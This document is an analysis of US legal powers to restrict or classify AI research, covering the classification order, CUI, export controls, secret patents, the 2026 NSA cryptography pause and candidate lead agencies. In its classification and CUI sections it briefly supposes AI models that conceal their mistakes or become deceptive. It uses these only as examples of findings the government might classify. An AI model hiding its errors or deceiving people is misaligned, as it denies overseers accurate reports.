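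Suppose the company develops the method under a classified contract. The ownership condition is met because the work is done for the government, and industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover classified information "developed by contractors." An official at the contracting agency decides what is classified, usually before the work starts, by approving a classification guide that lists which facts are classified, at what level and for how long. The engineers then apply the guide to what they write. If they discover something the guide does not cover and believe it should be classified, they must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. Methods the company had already invented remain its own, although the agency may classify the fact that it uses them. The hard disputes are over improvements, because a contract may pay for only the last tenth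 of the work on an idea the company had been developing for years.

The least settled case is that of a company that hands over the method for government testing without a development contract. The testers can classify their report, since whatever they write is government information. Whether they can classify the method itself depends on whether holding a copy amounts to control. Under NASA's rule for unsolicited ideas, *Proprietary information* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the agency may examine private information it receives to see whether it ought to be secret. If NASA accepts a proposal for support, it classifies the contents in the normal way. If it turns the proposal down, it can only advise the contractor why protection would be appropriate. The rule refers to such information as something NASA would classify "if it were under Government jurisdiction," which suggests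 that receiving a document is not enough to let the agency classify it. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, had the same wording in May 2025.

NASA's rule does not bind the agencies that test AI, and a lawyer for one of them could argue that a file on a government server is plainly under government control. Even if that argument won, it would do little to restrict the company's original file. The order's penalties apply to federal employees and to the government's contractors, licensees and grantees, so a company outside those groups could go on using and describing its own method. The testing agreement could change this by making the company promise secrecy, and the test results could change it too. If testers tell the company's cleared staff, in a classified briefing, which part of the method produces a dangerous ability, a later version built on that advice may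 incorporate classified information, which would leave the company less free to publish it.

Finally, if the government takes the company over, it owns the method, and an official with authority over the subject can classify it if they can describe the harm disclosure would do. The laboratory's papers remain unclassified until someone makes that decision, either method by method or through a classification guide. Classification also can't recover what has already left the company. Former employees who remember the method never signed a government secrecy agreement, and some may be working abroad. If the government buys only a tenth of the shares, the company still owns its methods. It is unclear under the order whether a majority stake would give the government "control" of them.

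### What the criminal law covers

An executive order cannot create a crime. The order's own penalties are administrative: a reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal or loss of access to classified information. Congress has passed several criminal laws that protect this information, but none covers all of it.

The main statute that punishes disclosure is section 793 of the federal criminal code, which dates from the Espionage Act of 1917, decades before the present classification system. It covers information "relating to the national defense," whether or not that information is classified. Anyone who has such information and willfully passes it to someone not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison. If the information is not in a document or other object, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.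 Courts have read "national defense" broadly, though they have also considered whether the government kept the information closely held. Delivering such information to a foreign government is a more serious offense that can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death.

Other laws do mention classification. Section 798 makes it a crime for anyone, including a publisher, to disclose classified information about codes or communications intelligence. It would probably protect the design of an AI system that the NSA used to break ciphers. Another provision punishes government employees and contractors who remove classified documents to keep them in an unauthorized place, and another forbids federal employees to give classified information to foreign agents. In 2000 President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made it a felony for officials to leak any classified information.

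Suppose an agency marks as Secret the finding that a certain training technique makes models conceal their mistakes, and a cleared engineer then discloses it at a conference. The engineer would lose the clearance and probably the job, and the government could sue for breach of the secrecy agreement. Criminal prosecution would be harder, because prosecutors would have to convince a jury that the finding relates to national defense. The insider offense in the Atomic Energy Act does not require that proof for Restricted Data.

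When a president classifies a technique by executive order, a researcher elsewhere who discovers it independently commits no crime by publishing it. This is probably the most important practical difference from the born secret rule, because laboratories often arrive at similar methods within months of each other.

### How much is secret without good reason

Officials who supervise the system agree that agencies classify too much. ISOO's director wrote to the president in 2025 of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification." The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created to advise on releasing records, called the problem "chronic" in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) and argued that it slows the sharing of intelligence. It cited the 9/11 Commission's interviews with the president and other senior officials, which remained classified more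 than two decades later against the commission's stated wishes. The board could be expected to take this view because its job is to promote disclosure, but ISOO is also responsible for protecting secrets.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) inspected 161 classified documents in fiscal 2024 and found errors in 34 percent. This is not a rate of overclassification, though people sometimes quote such numbers as one. The most common error was a missing list of sources, and others included wrong declassification dates. ISOO's review of classification guides is more worrying for anyone planning a national AI project, because engineers would depend on these guides to know what they may say. ISOO examined nine guides, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found all but one deficient in some way. Three either lacked specific reasons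 for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader.

Appeals give a more direct measure. When an agency refuses a request to declassify a document, the requester can eventually take the case to an interagency panel. In fiscal 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agency on 7. The agencies did poorly, but requesters appeal when they expect to win, and these documents were old. One set concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961.

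The panel is also slow. It decided 14 appeals that year, closed another 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 waiting. At 58 a year, clearing the queue would take about two decades even with no new appeals. More than half of the cases reached the panel because an agency missed its own deadline to answer. In August 2026, ISOO announced that the panel would vote on sending such cases back and would try to settle similar appeals together. An AI safety researcher who sought a test result this way would probably receive it long after the model had gone out of service.

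Limiting the number of officials who can classify has not solved the problem. In fiscal 2011 the government had 2,362 of them, then the lowest figure on record, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). The fiscal 2024 figure is about 30 percent lower, and ISOO still thinks many remaining officials do not need the power. At one agency, the four officials who held it had not used it in nearly 15 years. Most new secrets come from people copying existing markings into new documents, which nearly anyone with a clearance can do. A national AI project would have thousands of such people, and they would have strong reason to copy a marking without questioning it.

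### Easy to rewrite, slow to change

Because the regime is set by executive order, a president could quickly adapt it to AI without a vote in Congress. A new order could add a category for model capabilities, shorten the default classification period to two years, or require that findings about a model's misbehavior start out unclassified. A president could not make private research secret this way, because an executive order mainly directs the executive branch, but could revise any of the regime's rules within the government.

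The next president can undo all of it just as quickly, as presidents have done repeatedly. President Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978) favored openness whenever there was reasonable doubt about the need for secrecy. President Reagan replaced it in 1982 with an order that required officials to protect doubtful information as if it were classified until someone decided whether it should be. President Clinton restored the preference for openness in 1995, President George W. Bush removed it in 2003, and President Obama put it back in 2009. Bush also gave the intelligence agencies a veto over the appeals panel, and Obama took it away, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time. AI policy has already gone through one such reversal. The June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum in a single sentence and ordered a classified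 annex within 90 days, so part of the new policy is secret.

A president can undo secrecy as well as openness. The president can declassify executive branch documents on constitutional authority, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains. In July 2026 President Trump announced that one of his officials, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official quoted by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, warned that such a power could expose cyber exploits and endanger lives. A company that let the government classify its best training method by executive order would be relying on the restraint of every later president, whereas classification under the Atomic Energy Act would at least have a statutory basis.

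In practice, the regime has been more stable than this suggests. ISOO's director describes a system that has "operated largely unchanged for over seventy years," and the review that began in 2022 ran for more than two years without producing a new order. This is partly because agencies rely more on their classification guides, training courses and habits than on the order itself. If a president ruled that AI safety findings should start out unclassified, each agency would still have to rewrite its guides, and its staff would have to read them. At one agency that ISOO inspected in fiscal 2024, the guide met every requirement, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

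## What can the government restrict without classifying it?

Agencies hold much information that they want to protect but do not classify, such as tax returns, the floor plans of dams and a contractor's drawings of an aircraft part. Before 2010 they marked it with more than a hundred of their own labels, among them "For Official Use Only" and "Sensitive But Unclassified," and staff at one agency often did not know what another agency's label required. In November 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13556 to replace the labels with a single system, controlled unclassified information (CUI). ISOO, which also supervises classification, runs the system under regulations that took effect in November 2016.

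### What can carry the CUI label

Information counts as CUI only if the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or holds it, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it. An official's opinion that a document is sensitive is not enough. ISOO's public online registry lists more than a hundred categories and cites the legal basis for each. The labels that CUI replaced often had no legal basis, so a marking did not show whether a document was legally protected.

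No category in the registry obviously covers AI test results. An agency could put an unrepaired software flaw under the category for vulnerabilities in information systems, and a company's model architecture under the one for proprietary business information. Work with a military use could go under "controlled technical information." But if Commerce Department testers find, without using any company's secrets, that a common training technique makes models deceptive, the finding may fit none of the categories. In that case, the testers should leave it unmarked.

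The White House could fill that gap fairly easily. A government-wide policy is a sufficient basis for a new category, so a memorandum on AI evaluations could support one without a vote in Congress.

People do not need a security clearance to see controlled unclassified information (CUI). Holders may share it if access serves a "lawful government purpose," and foreigners can qualify unless the agency adds a marking that excludes them. This may be the system's most attractive feature for an AI laboratory with many foreign staff.

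### What contractors must do to hold it

A company that keeps CUI on its own computers for an agency normally has to meet SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements, including multi-factor login, encryption, records of who opened which files, and screening of staff before they get access. NIST issued a newer version in 2024, but the Pentagon told its contractors to keep using the old one.

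For years contractors vouched for their own compliance, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the ones it checked did not consistently apply the standard. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. Contractors assess themselves at first, but under the published timetable, contracts that involve CUI will start to require certification by outside assessors on November 10, 2026. For the most sensitive programs, government assessors check 24 additional requirements.

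None of this would satisfy Aschenbrenner, who worried about a determined foreign intelligence service. NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect ordinary sensitive files held by thousands of firms, many of them small. A frontier laboratory could meet all 110 requirements and still be an easy target for foreign intelligence services.

### What the label does not do

Under Executive Order 13556, marking information as Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) has no bearing on whether a law requires its disclosure. If a journalist requests a test report under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency needs one of the Act's exemptions to withhold it, and a CUI marking is not an exemption.

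The agency would often find an exemption anyway. One covers confidential commercial information, which would protect much of what a company tells the government about its model. Another covers information that a separate statute allows the agency to withhold, such as military technical data that cannot lawfully be exported without a license. The government can also withhold, for up to five years, commercially valuable results of joint research between a federal laboratory and a company. It would have more trouble withholding its own testers' findings about a model's misbehavior, because the exemption for internal deliberations protects drafts and advice better than facts.

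The CUI rules also don't cover information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was produced for one. There is no general crime of leaking CUI. A contractor's duties come from its contract, so a careless contractor usually risks losing the work or facing a claim that it misled the government about its security.

The government can restrict unclassified information by contract. A standard Pentagon clause forbids the contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval, unless the information is already public or the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. A laboratory bound by this clause would need permission to publish safety results covered by it, even if they carried no marking.

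### Unclassified nuclear information

Congress went further for one subject in 1981, when it added section 148 to the Atomic Energy Act. That section requires the Energy Department to prohibit the unauthorized spread of certain unclassified information about nuclear facilities, the security of nuclear material, and declassified weapon designs. The department calls this Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, and the category now appears in the CUI registry.

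The department may restrict information only if its spread could be expected to do significant harm by making it significantly more likely that someone will build a weapon illegally, or steal or sabotage nuclear material. It must also use the minimum restrictions necessary. Unlike ordinary CUI, the section subjects violators to civil fines and possible prosecution, and it works as an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. The department's regulations apply the section to government information and do not treat a private engineer's own ideas as controlled as soon as the engineer has them.

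An AI model that explained how to disable the alarms at a plutonium storage facility might reproduce information in this category, but the section does not cover training methods or tests of a model's hacking ability.

### Export controls and published research

Export controls apply to privately funded work because they depend on what the item is and where it is going. The Commerce Department administers the main set, the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover both items and "technology," the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Explaining a controlled process to a foreign engineer in California counts as an export to the engineer's home country, unless the engineer is a permanent resident or has asylum. A willful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

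The main exception is published information. Unclassified technology falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, whether in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. So does fundamental research, which the regulations define as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy for commercial or security reasons. The regulations are stricter for certain encryption software.

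If the Commerce Department put a training method on its control list, a laboratory might need a license to send the method privately to a colleague in Beijing, but could post it online for the whole world without one. Export controls therefore help a company protect a method it wants to keep secret, but do little to stop it from publishing one. The State Department, which runs a separate and stricter regime for weapons, has claimed power over online publication as well. In 2013 it told an American group to take down files for printing a gun, on the theory that putting them online was an export.

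A researcher can also lose the exception by agreeing to let a sponsor block publication for national security reasons. The work then no longer counts as fundamental research, and sharing unpublished results with a foreign colleague, even in the same building, may require a license. A safety team on a national project would probably be in this position from the start, since its contract would give some agency a veto over publication.

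In January 2025, Commerce issued a rule to extend export controls to the weights of the largest closed models, but not to published weights. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the department instead applied export controls directly to two named products, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order restricted only foreign access, but that included foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a student in Ohio, as well as companies abroad, such as one in Shanghai. An online service can't easily tell which of its customers are foreign nationals, so the order shut the models down for everyone.

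The regulations let Commerce restrict a product quickly by notifying a single company by letter that the product now needs an export license, without publishing a rule or adding the product to any list. It did so with Nvidia's best AI chips in 2022. Congress exempted the department's export decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for federal rules, including the usual right to challenge an agency in court. A company that wants to fight such a letter has to argue that the department exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, and it still needs the license in the meantime.

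The Center for American Progress says the administration took control of model releases without explicit statutory authority. That fairly describes the later practice of approving releases by request, but it is a weaker criticism of the June order, because the 2018 Act delegates broad power over exports. The center allows that another administration might have done the same, and it proposes mandatory disclosure and access to courts as the remedy. Commerce's own guidance supports a better legal objection to the order. Since 2009 the department had generally treated letting a foreign customer use a computer remotely as a service, not an export, and customers who type questions to a model on Anthropic's servers never receive the model.

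The order restricted use more than speech. It stopped people from running the models, but it is not known to have stopped Anthropic from describing them.

### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order private inventors who apply for a patent to keep their own inventions secret. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, the Patent Office screens every new application for subjects that might affect national security and refers the likely ones to the agencies concerned. If the head of an interested agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent. The inventor may not reveal the invention to anyone who did not already know of it. Violating the order can lead to two years in prison and the loss of the patent claim.

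A secrecy order lasts a year, and agencies can renew it indefinitely. The applicant may petition for permission to disclose the invention to particular people, according to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025), and may claim compensation for damage the order causes. Some orders mainly restrict export and leave the inventor free to deal with other Americans, while others require the inventor to handle the application like a classified document.

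The number of orders has risen quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, has these totals:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

Of the 356 new orders in 2024, the Navy asked for 168, the Air Force for 113 and the NSA for two, the NSA's only requests in the five years. There were 145 export-control orders, and 94 orders covered classified material, up from eight the year before. The figures don't show why the number of classified orders rose. The total number of orders had reached 6,543 by the end of fiscal 2025, according to the video *Your patent sucks*.

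Most of these orders cover work that the government funded and would have controlled anyway. The relevant ones here are those imposed on inventors with no government connection, which officials call "John Doe" orders. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 43 of them among the 85 new orders in fiscal 2018 and noted that the government had not released its criteria. The figure for fiscal 2025 was 18, according to the video. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) had earlier noted that nobody had ever successfully challenged such an order in court.

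The Act's obvious weakness for AI is that it applies only to people who seek patents. A laboratory that keeps its training method as a trade secret, or simply publishes it, sends the Patent Office nothing. American law also doesn't allow patents on abstract mathematics, though it does allow them on machines that apply it. Still, the large companies routinely file for patents, and a Navy reviewer could take an interest in something their engineers regarded as a product feature.

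### The cryptographers and the NSA

In the 1970s, academics were starting to end the NSA's near monopoly on serious American cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might violate arms-export rules by presenting cryptography papers at international meetings. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped mailing out a paper for several months while its lawyers looked into the matter. The paper described RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the internet.

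The following spring the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, issued secrecy orders on two privately made devices. One was a cipher machine designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a cheap voice scrambler for telephones, made by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. Nicolai's group also went to the press, and the government lifted its order by October. Meanwhile, Justice Department lawyers told the White House science adviser that using the arms-export rules to license cryptographers' publications was unconstitutional.

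Admiral Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA, then wanted Congress to give the agency explicit power over cryptography research. He also opened talks with the universities. The American Council on Education convened a study group of academics and NSA representatives, which in February 1981 recommended a voluntary arrangement instead of a law. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to make changes or not to publish, giving reasons where it could. If the two sides disagreed, a five-member committee would offer an opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could still publish regardless of the committee's opinion. Davida, who sat on the study group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would damage the field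 and that the case for it had not been made.

By the usual account, researchers submitted about 200 papers over the first several years. The NSA objected to fewer than ten, and researchers changed most of those. The scheme gave the agency an early look at the field and ended the fight over legislation. It seems to have kept little mathematics secret, since academic cryptography grew rapidly through the 1980s, with regular international conferences, and RSA went into commercial products.

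The arrangement faced a more serious test when the author worked for a company. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which sold a lot of equipment to the government, agreed. A copy then reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. Federal contracts gave a company reasons to comply, apart from the law, that did not apply to a tenured professor, who could refuse the NSA with little risk.

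President Reagan drew a general rule from these years and from a parallel dispute over Soviet access to American laboratories. His 1985 National Security Decision Directive 189 states that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify the work where security requires control. The directive was meant to prevent informal pressure on unclassified research.

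### The cryptography findings of December 2026

AI has brought the dispute back. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

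On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, and did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's cyber agency, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid and agreed that there was no immediate threat.

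By then the NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine anything further to a small team working closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also named Google. Its two anonymous sources said that all three companies had paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November. According to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, it was unclear whether all of them had complied. None of the three has publicly described the request.

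The joint statement cites no order or statute that required any of this. It describes "close consultation on what to disclose and when." It is hard to find an available power that would have compelled the companies to stop.

The Atomic Energy Act does not apply to the mathematics of codes. The president's classification order would cover the NSA's own reports on the findings, but probably not the companies' privately funded discoveries. CUI rules would apply to the agency's copy but not the company's. The Invention Secrecy Act would apply only if there were a patent application. The NSA sets cryptographic requirements for military and classified networks, but it has no general authority over what private mathematicians study.

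Export controls already cover tools for defeating encryption, so the Commerce Department could plausibly require a license before a laboratory shared an unpublished attack on encryption with its foreign staff, or let foreign customers use a model that produces such attacks. It could not easily use these controls to stop the laboratory from publishing a paper.

The strongest candidate is section 798 of the criminal code, the law against disclosing secrets about codes. Its unusually loose definition of classified information covers anything an agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution for national security reasons, and does not mention who owns it. The government protects some of its own secrets with the same public algorithms that banks use, so a prosecutor could argue that a flaw in one of them concerns a "cryptographic system of the United States." Using the section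 against a mathematician who had received nothing from the government would be new, and a judge might well read it more narrowly. Even if it applied, it would punish disclosure but would not require anyone to stop doing research.

The remaining basis for restriction is the companies' own agreement, given under some pressure. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a statement in which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the companies' conduct to the White House Accord, saying they had committed in it to act responsibly. But the accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and its published subjects are internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies may be bound by unpublished nondisclosure terms they accepted when they let the government test their models.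 They had also seen Commerce act against Anthropic in June.

Ordinary disclosure practice could explain the silence about methods without any fear of the government. Researchers who find a flaw in widely used software normally tell the people who can repair it and wait before publishing. Here, the repair means replacing cryptography across much of the internet, and both companies are bringing forward their own migration to the first half of 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast that deciding who sees such work is properly the government's job, according to Reuters. The pause in research is harder to explain this way, because the joint statement defends continued testing and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

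Any formal rule would be a larger step. The NSA is considering requiring people who do sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry to hold government clearances and to show the agency significant findings first. It is also considering limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these measures would be binding or which agency would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. The pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, one source said, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

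The other source said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, so that they could no longer read it. The current classification order would not allow this for privately funded work unless the government gained control of the work.

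## Which secrecy powers would each candidate lead agency bring?

A national AI project would give the government control of much AI work, and the lead agency would decide which secrecy powers to use on it. Five candidates cover most of the realistic choices. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Defense Department includes the NSA. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates all the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department contains NIST, where a small office called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. The fifth is a new agency that Congress would have to create.

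### What moves with the agency

The Energy Department often comes up because of the Manhattan Project comparison, but putting an AI project there would not make its work born secret. Whether information is Restricted Data depends on its subject, not on which agency holds it. The department's regulations let its classification director decide whether "nuclear-related information" is Restricted Data, but give the director no such power over other information. The Atomic Energy Act would not cover a cheaper way to train a language model, whether a physicist at Los Alamos or a student at Stanford found it.

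A project can't escape the Atomic Energy Act by choosing a lead agency other than the Energy Department. If the Pentagon trained a model on bomb-test data, the Energy Department would still decide whether the weights were Restricted Data. Every agency with access to such data must appoint an official to manage it and must send its own rules for that data to the Energy Department for review before issuing them. The Department of Commerce's *Classification, Declassification, and Public Availability of National Security Information* (2001), which sets that department's secrecy rules, names the Act as the one exception to the president's classification order.

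An Energy Department project could draw on the Energy Secretary's power to classify information under the presidential order, thousands of people with clearances, and guarded sites with classified computers. It would also adopt the weapons laboratories' practice of reviewing papers before outsiders see them. An AI method could well be classified there, but as national security information. The classification would have to meet the same conditions as at the Pentagon and carry an expiry date, and an outsider who discovered the method independently could publish it.

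### Five candidates compared

The classification levels below come from the Federal Register's *Original Classification Authority* (2010), the list of officials that President Obama issued with his December 2009 classification order.

| | Energy | Defense, with the NSA | Director of National Intelligence | Commerce, with NIST and CAISI | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over Restricted Data | Decides what is in the category and releases it | Shares decisions with Energy on the military use of weapons | Shares decisions with Energy on foreign nuclear programs | None | None, unless Congress provides it |
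| Highest level its head may classify | Top Secret | Top Secret | Top Secret | Secret | None, until the president grants it |
| Compartments | Own special access programs; extra limits on weapon design data | Own special access programs; the NSA manages signals intelligence compartments | Sets the rules for all intelligence compartments | Cannot create any | Cannot create any without the president's authorization |
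| Main protections for unclassified information | Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Controlled technical information; a statute shielding the NSA's activities | A statute shielding intelligence sources and methods | Proprietary business information; export controls | Existing CUI categories, plus any that Congress adds |
| Publishing | Routine at the science laboratories, after review at the weapons laboratories | Selective, mostly advice to defenders | Mostly summaries and threat assessments | Openness is the stated policy | Depends on its staff and its statute |

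The row on classification levels is the easiest to misread, because Top Secret authority does not make an agency secretive. NASA's administrator has that authority, yet NASA publishes a great deal, partly because the 1958 law that created the agency requires it to share its findings widely. The NSA's director is not on the list of original classifiers and instead classifies under authority delegated by the Secretary of Defense. Most officials on the list may delegate their authority to subordinates in this way (Aftergood 2010, *Obama Designates and Limits Original Classifiers*).

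Commerce could lose control over its own findings because no one in the department may originally classify information as Top Secret. If CAISI's testers found something whose release might do exceptionally grave damage, they would have to refer the decision to an agency with Top Secret authority. If that agency classified the finding, Commerce would need its agreement to publish it later.

The differences over compartments matter more in practice. Commerce cannot create special access programs, so a Commerce project that needed one would have to use another department's. Here too, the type of information can matter more than the agency. A model trained on intercepted messages would almost certainly go into a signals intelligence compartment, and the intelligence agencies would control access to it even if another department had paid for the training.

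The NSA would also have some say over the computers used for classified work. In June 2026 President Trump designated its director as national manager for national security systems, a role that concerns the security of the government's classified and military networks (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). An Energy or Commerce project that did classified work would therefore have to meet the NSA's technical standards.

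The Pentagon has the longest experience with large secret programs built by private companies, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expected a national project to look like. It is also struggling to manage its growing volume of classified material. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (November 2026) reported that officials were introducing a system to make this easier.

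### Statutes that protect unclassified facts

Two of the candidates can refuse to release information that nobody has classified, using laws that Congress wrote for them alone.

The National Security Agency Act of 1959 provides that no law requires the NSA to disclose its organization or anything about its activities. Courts treat this as an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency doesn't have to show that disclosure would do harm. After Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had broken into its systems, a privacy group asked the NSA for its communications with the company. The NSA refused to say whether it had any, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. An NSA-led AI project could likewise refuse to say whether it had dealt with a laboratory, or whether a safety test had taken place.

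The Director of National Intelligence has a duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, a duty the head of the CIA held until 2004. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court read this duty very broadly, letting the CIA withhold the names of university researchers who had worked on MKULTRA, its program of experiments on controlling human behavior. The Court counted the researchers as intelligence sources because they had supplied information the agency needed. By that reasoning, a machine learning professor under contract to an intelligence-led project might also count as a source.

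Commerce has no comparable secrecy power. It can protect a company's trade secrets, but it would struggle to withhold its own testers' conclusions about a model unless someone classified them.

### An agency with no history

A new agency would begin without any authority to classify. Under the 2009 list, an agency head who lacks that authority and has an exceptional need to classify something must refer the matter to the head of an agency with that authority, or to the director of ISOO if the right agency isn't clear. A president can grant the authority quickly. ISOO's notes on the White House (1995) list of classifiers show that President George W. Bush gave Top Secret authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security on January 23, 2003, a day before the department formally came into existence. He did the same for the Director of National Intelligence on April 21, 2005, the day the first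 director took office.

Congress can do more than the president. The law that created the Department of Homeland Security also gave it a new category of protected unclassified information, covering what companies voluntarily report about weaknesses in power grids and other critical infrastructure. Congress could similarly protect AI companies' safety reports, or it could instead require an AI agency to publish its test results.

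A new agency might still inherit the secrecy habits of older ones, and the Atomic Energy Commission is a precedent. Congress created it as a civilian body after a fight to take nuclear energy away from the Army. But when it opened in January 1947, it took over the Army's laboratories, contractors and secret files, and many of the people who knew how to run them. A new AI agency would need cleared staff and secure buildings in its first months, and could get them most quickly by borrowing from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

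### Do habits matter more than powers?

Energy, Defense and the intelligence agencies can all classify at the highest level under the same order, and a president can give any other agency the same authority in a day. One could conclude that the legal comparison is irrelevant and that what matters is whether an agency's staff are used to publishing.

The best numbers support this view, though they are old. Harper (2026), in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, cites ISOO's figures for 2017, which recorded 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which people carried existing markings into new documents. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. ISOO then stopped publishing the totals because agencies' data were so unreliable, but even with a large error, derivative decisions would far outnumber original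 ones. Harper also points out that the CIA often overrules the State Department after it approves a document for release, even though the heads of both agencies have Top Secret authority and are bound by the same order. Some of the disagreement must reflect the different things they have to protect, but Harper attributes it to a lack of objective standards.

More recently, CAISI published test results even though its agreements with the companies did not provide for public transparency. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it released results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

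Commerce's habit of openness does not guarantee full disclosure, however. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator promoted by the NSA. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened the generator, and NIST told people to stop using it. NIST had been open about the standard, but it did not know, or did not tell the public, what the NSA knew.

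The Energy Department's history shows how much one official can change and how Congress can respond with new restrictions. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary revealed 204 nuclear tests that the government had kept secret, and she later released much more, all without a change to the Atomic Energy Act. In 1998 Congress, worried that nuclear data was being released by mistake as agencies opened their old files, ordered them to check those files for it before release. The department's regulations still require that review. O'Leary's successors could drop her policy, but the department can't drop the review on its own because Congress ordered it.

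So the argument from habit is strongest inside a national project, where the government already owns the information and almost any official could find a lawful reason to classify it. The staff's habits would then settle most questions. The argument is much weaker for outsiders. A private researcher who wants to publish, or a journalist who wants a test report, depends on what the agency can legally compel or withhold, and even an NSA official who favored openness would still have a statute that permits withholding. Harper's own remedy is also a change in the law, since she revives the Moynihan Commission's recommendation of a statute. Congress had set up the commission to study government secrecy, and it recommended a statute because it found the "culture of secrecy" so entrenched.

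### Who was in charge in late 2026

Leadership had been shifting toward the security agencies since the summer. The Congressional Research Service counted nine tasks in Executive Order 14409. NIST had a part in one, a Treasury-led framework for companies to disclose their models. The Energy Department had none, although a presidential memorandum three days later told it to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, alongside the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA. The NSA received the classified testing of models.

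On October 4 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, above this arrangement as head of the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States in the lead on AI and to protect Americans' interests. It is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its report is due around February 1, 2027.

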